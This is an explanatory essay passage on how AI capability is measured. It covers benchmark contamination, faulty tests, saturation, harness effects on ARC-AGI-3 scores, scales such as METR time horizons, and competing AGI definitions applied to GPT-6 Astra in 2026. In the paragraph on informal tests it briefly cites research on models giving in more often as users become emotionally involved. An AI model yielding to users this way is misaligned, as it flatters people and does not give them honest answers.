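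SWE-bench Verified had the same problem three years later, because its items come from public websites. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each item for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Given part of the sentence describing the Django problem, GPT-5.2 produced the original programmer's fix, including the exact condition about a missing username or password. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution from the item's ID number alone. A model that remembers a solution might also have been able to solve the problem without it, but we can no longer tell from its score.

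### Faulty items

Contamination usually raises benchmark scores, while many faulty items lower them. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It chose 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these items.

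The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the program. For example, one item called for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of software. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name used in the original programmer's solution but never mentioned in the task description. A model that made the improvement correctly but gave the function a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the items, the tests covered work that the description didn't request. One such item described a single error in a mathematics program, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

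The faulty items amount to about 82 of the full 500. If a programmer without inside knowledge could pass none of them, that programmer could score at most about 84%, only three points above the record. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution has also memorized the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a guess, based on a later version of Django, about a setting that the tests needed but the report did not specify.

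The audit covered only items that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct programs. It was bad at finding tests that accept wrong programs, because those tests would mostly be among the items that models solved. The benchmark may therefore have overrated models on some items and underrated them on others.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that set too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

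### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too high to separate systems. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point 14 months after its launch in July 2025. It began as 50 research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that such problems can take experts weeks. The best model at launch solved about 5%. The record then rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro, 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro, and 97.6% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

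The last figure comes from a corrected set of problems. Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems that January, one of them in the grading program, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it released a revised version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 43 problems in the new Tier 4, two of them public. If Epoch scored Astra on the other 41, then 97.6% means it got 40 right.

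Some of the rise could come from the corrections, since a model that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the answer key is wrong. The problems also changed, so the 5% and 97.6% scores are not from the same test. Even so, the corrections are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had seen many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tested this on the older set, where OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, the opposite of what would be expected if seeing the problems had helped. The difference could be chance, since there were so few problems, and the test was of an earlier model than Astra.

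A saturated test can't show how far ahead the leading model is, or whether its successor is better. For Epoch's replacement, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system gets credit for proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and can spend at most $300 on each problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, in the same season that it scored 98% on another test of very hard mathematics. Neither percentage measures the distance to general intelligence, because each depends on how difficult the chosen problems were.

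### Measuring the wrong thing

A benchmark can have secret questions, a correct answer key and plenty of room for scores to rise, and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a test of "reasoning" has low construct validity, a high score on it is weak evidence of reasoning ability.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, about a third compared the models with people, and only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured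 what it was supposed to. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, is a reasonable test that can be used to support unjustified claims. Each problem requires reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and a mistake in any of them leads to a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues considered GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning, which its makers also meant it to measure. A benchmark's sample of problems can also be unrepresentative. Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them does not predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

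The exams given to GPT-4 had another problem, which new questions could not have solved. Passing a bar exam suggests that a person has wider legal skills, but Chollet's argument implies that a machine could pass without them. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They thought studies of professionals using language models at work would be more informative.

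People also build more benchmarks for abilities that are easy to score. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complained that very few users want a chatbot to solve mathematics problems or answer complex science questions, though the standard tests are full of both. He had tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional abilities. He thought the shortage of such tests makes these abilities seem unimportant, which reduces interest in building tests for them.

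### ARC-AGI and the attempt to measure learning

Chollet tried to design his own benchmark so that it would test learning and stored knowledge would not help. An item in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three tries to draw the whole result. Every item has its own rule, and the items for official scoring are secret. The items require only basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and symmetry.

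*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that language models without extended reasoning, like those behind the early chat assistants, still performed poorly on this test in March 2026. Such models had begun to pass professional exams long before then, and that contrast is the best argument for the test. But the grids were not a pure measure of intelligence either, because the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by brute force, with a program that searched through combinations of ready-made operations.

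Scores began to rise sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and questions whether models that produce the right grid have learned a rule they can reuse on closely related problems. The foundation also has doubts, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so keeping the real items secret gives little protection if the training covers almost everything like them.

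ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and no statement of the goal. It has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how economically the player manages this:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

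Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by a middling performer among the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. That shows people can complete the games without preparation, but not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% may be about as good as a typical tester.

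At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

### One model, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and turns during a test.

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software must resend any earlier material the model needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness resends the model's written notes but discards the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI found in July that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again before every move, and that the harness also dropped the oldest history once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and had the software condense old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

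ARC Prize now also runs tests with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features a developer designed for its own model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

| Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
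|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many people compared the last row with the first, as The Next Web admits it did in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, because only the model differs between them.

The higher score is still informative. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can't do this has a disadvantage no human tester had. OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its ordinary products and did not design it for these games. Researchers at Duke University, by contrast, built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, while the adapter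 score is better evidence of what a user of the product would get.

Astra beat people by the benchmark's own measure, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledged that Astra had surpassed them. It still declined to call Astra AGI, although others were doing so, because the benchmark's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. It had already said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

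Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. The foundation maintains that reading the grids is not what limits the models, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one can track progress from GPT-4 to Astra. A test hard enough for Astra would give GPT-4 a score near zero, and a test that suited GPT-4 would give Astra nearly full marks. Epoch's Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks together by applying the test designers' model of ability and difficulty, known as item-response theory, to AI systems:

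expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As with Chatbot Arena's ratings, a computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models and tests connect them.

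Epoch puts GPT-4 at 125.8 on this scale, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The next table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, with α set to 0.1.

| Difficulty of the benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 83% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 140 | 19% | 73% | 94% |
| 170 | 1% | 12% | 43% |

The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra corresponds to less than two percentage points on the easiest benchmark and 31 on the hardest. A large gain in capability can therefore produce only a small gain in score near the top or bottom of a benchmark's range.

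A single scale makes sense only if the benchmarks have something in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires that several tests of mathematics agree with one another and that the pattern of agreement distinguish mathematics from other abilities. If all scores rise together, the index may reflect general ability, or only that newer models have had more of every kind of training. The index also averages out jaggedness, so two models with the same rating can have quite different weaknesses. Neither a rating of 150 nor one of 167 corresponds to the level of a person.

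### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success on a task that takes people time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log h − log t)))

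This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, more than 270 times GPT-4's.

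The 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working. The model would fail at about half of tasks that long, so an employer could not give it two days of work and leave it unsupervised. The benchmark tasks also have clear goals and results that can be scored, unlike much office work.

METR's scale has a ceiling too, and Mythos Preview reached it. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, a tester needs tasks on both sides of that length, including long ones the model often fails. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is only a lower limit. Later models could be much better, but these tasks couldn't measure by how much. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to time it.

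### When to use a benchmark and when to improvise

| | Benchmark | Informal test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Up to thousands of items, but only of kinds that someone can score | A handful of prompts, on anything the tester can think of |
| Repeatability | High, if testers report the harness and settings | Low, unless the tester keeps every prompt and result |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak once the items are public, better if they stay private | Good for a new prompt, weaker once the prompt is famous |
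| Speed | Months or years to build, then quick to repeat | Minutes |

Benchmarks are good for finding out which of two models writes better code, whether this year's model improves on last year's, or how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake. Answering these questions requires testing models on many items under identical conditions. User votes can also rank models, but they don't show which answers were correct.

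An informal test is better for finding out whether a model suits a particular person's work, or whether it can do something nobody has tried before. It can also refute a sweeping claim quickly. One good drawing that the model didn't copy is enough to disprove the claim that no language model can draw. In long collaborations, people may also notice things that a standard test misses. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that fixed, separate questions help researchers repeat a result but miss changes over the course of a conversation, such as a model giving in more often as its user becomes more emotionally involved. Both work at a company called Evolutionairy AI and are proposing their own kind of assessment, but Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations illustrates their point well.

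An informal test can also become a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that mathematicians and AI companies had been using Erdős's problems as an unofficial yardstick before Epoch fixed a list and a budget. Until then, a company could announce the one conjecture its model had settled without saying how many others it had tried. With the fixed list, readers can see that Astra settled two problems and left 66 open.

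## Definitions and scorecards for AGI

A benchmark score does not show how close a system is to AGI unless someone has first specified which abilities AGI requires and how much of each. Several groups have tried to define this since ChatGPT came out. Their standards differ so much that one system can meet the easiest and fall far short of the hardest. This helps explain why people argued in September 2026 over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

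### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and her co-authors reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing their own in 2023. They decided that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and should cover both the range and level of its abilities. They required a system to be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed, but not to have a body. A system that could do the work would count even if no company had put it to use.

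Their grid crosses six levels of performance with two degrees of generality.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | A website that pays people to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
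| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish | None |

A system's general level is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher one on a few. Morris and her co-authors thought the best language models of 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple programs but only emerging overall. Above the emerging level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English is judged against that of fluent, literate people. The step from emerging to competent is larger than it sounds because the comparison group is also more skilled.

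Morris and her co-authors also used the grid to sort other people's definitions. They matched the emerging level to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already existed, and the competent level to most of the other definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, came closest to the virtuoso level. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using standards three levels apart.

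Astra is harder to place than ChatGPT was. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). These percentages don't show where Astra would rank among skilled adults. Its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games include a comparison with people, but only on one kind of task. Astra is probably well above the emerging level on a great deal of work with text and software. Grading it would require testing the model and skilled people on the same wide range of tasks, and Morris and her co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that no standard set of tests for this existed.

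### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) produced a score. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and gave each one 10% of the total score. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together.

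| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
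| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57, and each entry is itself a sum. The 7 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction (2), planning (1) and understanding what other people know (2), half marks for finding hidden patterns (2 out of 4), and zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

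Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models came from sight and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 scored by Hendrycks and colleagues lacked. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The total doubled although the scores for three of the ten abilities (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not change.

The marking is strict, and GPT-4 got no points for understanding what other people know, although it had done about as well as six-year-olds on Michal Kosinski's false-belief tasks. A zero is reasonable if the standard is an educated adult, but a reader who sees only the score might think GPT-4 had no such ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the tasks without fixing a set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system using the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

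Equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considered a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed earns it 9 points, although a system that can't retain anything new may not be generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the ordinary average because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with a total score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and that people should report all ten scores along with the total.

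Changing the weights affects GPT-5's total only modestly. If memory storage counted for 20% and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If speed were left out, it would score 60%. Changing the kind of average matters far more. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability. This would fit the idea that one missing ability is disabling, but it would also hide all the progress between the two models.

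The zero for memory storage raises another problem, since assistants can now keep written notes between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded long prompts and searches of stored documents as workarounds that give a false impression of generality. They expected these to fail on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience, and suggested adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the choice between weights and notes a detail. He cared whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and said that simply writing things down had worked far better than people expected two years earlier.

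The scorecard's examples mostly support Brockman. An assistant with good notes could recall an address from that morning, or format a balance sheet by a rule the user explained on Monday. Notes would probably help less with a skill that is hard to put into words. If a grader accepts notes, a recent assistant could gain several points for memory without any change to the underlying model.

### A profile instead of a total

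Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also lists ten abilities but does not add up their scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

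A tester would first give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability, using secret, independently checked questions. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools, and the tester would calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each ability. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group would be easier to outperform than "well-educated" suggests, and the results would show the whole spread of human ability.

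Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10% of the total score.

In their view, a system that falls below the human median on any ability has a significant weakness. GPT-4 would very likely have fallen below the median on learning. A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all of them would match almost anyone on every ability tested.

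If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be about one in eleven. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have a better all-round profile than most people.

The framework can't yet show whether Astra or any other system meets the standard. The three profiles by Burnell and colleagues describe imaginary systems, and the researchers found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Early chat assistants were weak in several of these areas, so the missing tests are among the most important.

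### Stages, money and task lists

In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff about a scale with five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents that take actions, innovators that help with inventions, and organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. ChatGPT clearly belonged to the first stage at its launch. Astra has reached at least the third, since it can operate ordinary software by itself. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it also helped improve a mathematical result about gaps between prime numbers, which looks like fourth-stage work. But its score of 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests that it is still unreliable as an agent. The stages describe kinds of use and have no passing scores, so a system can enter one before it has mastered the previous one.

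OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard. Brookings pointed out that this standard requires a system to outperform people, while the other definitions Brookings compared require only that a system match them. An economic standard is attractive because it concerns things people already pay for. Morris and her co-authors objected that it leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons. They raised a similar objection to a test from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, which gives an AI system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million.

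An AI could also meet a financial definition of AGI through narrow success. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues replied that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used a still looser standard in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reported that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away", though he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

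Gary Marcus prefers to judge AGI by lists of tasks. In a bet he offered Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) named five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Succeeding at three would be enough to count as AGI. At the end of 2024 he made a new bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about progress. They agreed on ten tasks, odds of 10 to 1, and a deadline of the end of 2027. Succeeding at eight would count as strong evidence of generality.

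Their list drops the kitchen task and keeps the other four. It adds learning a new video game, writing accurate biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and three much harder tasks: writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Ordinary competent people could do only the other seven, so a system that does eight of the ten must complete at least one of the prize-level tasks.

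The early assistants were nowhere near this standard, since they could not write a biography without a risk of inventing facts. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post, which readers reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI system had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra has come close to some of them. It learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, and OpenAI used it to convert a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, into a form that a computer can check. But commercial video games are much larger than ARC's, and the bet requires converting any proof from the mathematical literature, not just one.

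### September 2026

Earlier in 2026 Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there" in thinking that AGI had arrived. At Astra's launch on 3 September he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

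Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot noted that he had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time and Astra the second.

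The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, reported that Brockman had used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it wrongly described as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's wording is about most economically valuable work. That is a demanding standard, and OpenAI's published results for Astra don't show that the model meets it.

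Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. That is a good reason to want a criterion from him before giving his opinion much weight, though it doesn't make him wrong.

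On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. The society acknowledged that none of these tests is generally accepted. They range from the Turing test and psychological tests to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The society had Turing test results only for earlier GPT models. It found evidence for Astra in several areas, including reasoning, computer use and software engineering, but nobody had directly tested the model in others.

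The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and that Astra had only formalized and checked it. But OpenAI had announced the proof within days of the AGI claims, which made it seem like further support for them. The proof was also still awaiting independent scrutiny.

Other sceptics focused on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that had attracted the most attention. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age that it measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He thought the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. This is a fair objection to relying on one score, but it doesn't rule out a collection of tests like the one Burnell and colleagues propose.

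*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, applies a definition of AGI that the firm had published in August 2025. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. It judged Astra good at building tools, since Astra had written its own software libraries while playing the ARC games. It gave Astra a bare pass on learning, because what Astra learned was lost when the session ended, and rated collaboration as its weakest point.

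Forrester deserves credit for committing to a criterion in advance, but the criterion is generous. The first of its four stages requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, identify gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its work using memory and self-criticism. The system only has to be effective in a specific domain and under close supervision, and it is hard to see why that should count as general. Forrester's "competent AGI" is also a much lower standard than Google DeepMind's, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

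Two weeks after the launch, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported that researchers who had used the term for decades were also divided. Agüera y Arcas still thought that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel's objection concerns the level of Astra's work and Bach's concerns how efficiently it learned, while Agüera y Arcas was judging only its breadth.

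### Who has moved the bar

Forrester accused the critics of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any person. Marcus is the main example, and the complaint has some substance. His 2022 standard required three tasks out of five, and a system that understood films and novels and wrote long programs without errors would have met it. His 2024 list requires eight tasks out of ten, and the same achievements count for only three. Between Brundage's bet and Astra, Marcus also put his name to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires no prize-winning work. In September 2026 he went back to the ten tasks, the hardest of the three standards.

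Marcus's ten tasks can reasonably be defended. He published them about 20 months before Astra came out, so he did not invent them to exclude it, and an optimist who had worked at OpenAI accepted the terms. Bettors also have reason to choose tasks hard enough to make the outcome uncertain. But a good bet about progress isn't necessarily a good definition of general intelligence. Almost nobody could do eight of the ten, and Chen and colleagues made the same point in *Nature* when they treated revolutionary discoveries as unnecessary for general intelligence.

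Critics have also had good reasons to change their standards. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence, which people had once thought it would need. After that, chess was no longer a reasonable test of general intelligence. The same applies to a short Turing test that a model passes by imitating someone who knows little. Raising the standard is legitimate when a machine's success shows that the old test measured something other than general intelligence, but it is harder to defend when the only objection to the test is that a machine passed it.

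The opposite complaint is that companies have lowered the bar to a level they can reach. OpenAI set the demanding standard in its 2018 charter. In the spring of 2026, Brockman expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he was calling the idea fuzzy and inviting users to judge for themselves. Huang's criterion was at first a short-lived app, and later he gave none. Both men's companies benefit if customers and investors believe AGI has arrived, whereas a critic mainly risks his reputation, though Marcus also risks the money he bet.

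Lowering a standard can also be legitimate. A definition that requires more than any individual can do describes something beyond human-level intelligence, and anyone who notices this should correct it. OpenAI could argue that its charter's standard was too high, since few people outperform others at most kinds of work. It would then have to state the new standard, which neither Brockman nor the launch posts did.

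According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart after machines won at chess and Go, but now the leading companies are trying to remove it. Both complaints can be true because they are mostly about different people at different times.

Writing the standard down in advance makes later changes to it visible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, gives Hendrycks and colleagues' definition a high mark for this reason. Psychologists had already set its ten areas, so nobody can quietly drop one in which a favoured system does badly. The paper found the definition less clear about whether a system may have help from a prompt. This gap is serious because GPT-4's success at simple sums depended on whether someone told it to write out the steps.

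### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Some people think they will know AGI when they see it. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that by this standard he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, called o3 a "jagged AGI". The model could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, so it handled jobs such as comparison shopping much as a person would. Judging AGI on sight draws on everything an experienced user has noticed, but other people can't check the judgment, and it is prone to the same errors as any casual impression.

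Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had questioned GPT-4's exam results, responded to the excitement over o3 by arguing that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the first nuclear weapon, which had clearly worked and changed world politics at once. They expected AGI's arrival to be neither clear nor immediately transformative, because no particular level of ability marks a sudden change and a new technology's effects depend on how people adopt it. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganize.

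People care about AGI because of what they expect it to do to the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties only loosely predict its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a much better version of o3 that could find any information online and run any program it needed. It would beat everyone at chess by downloading a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real jobs. They concluded that people can only decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

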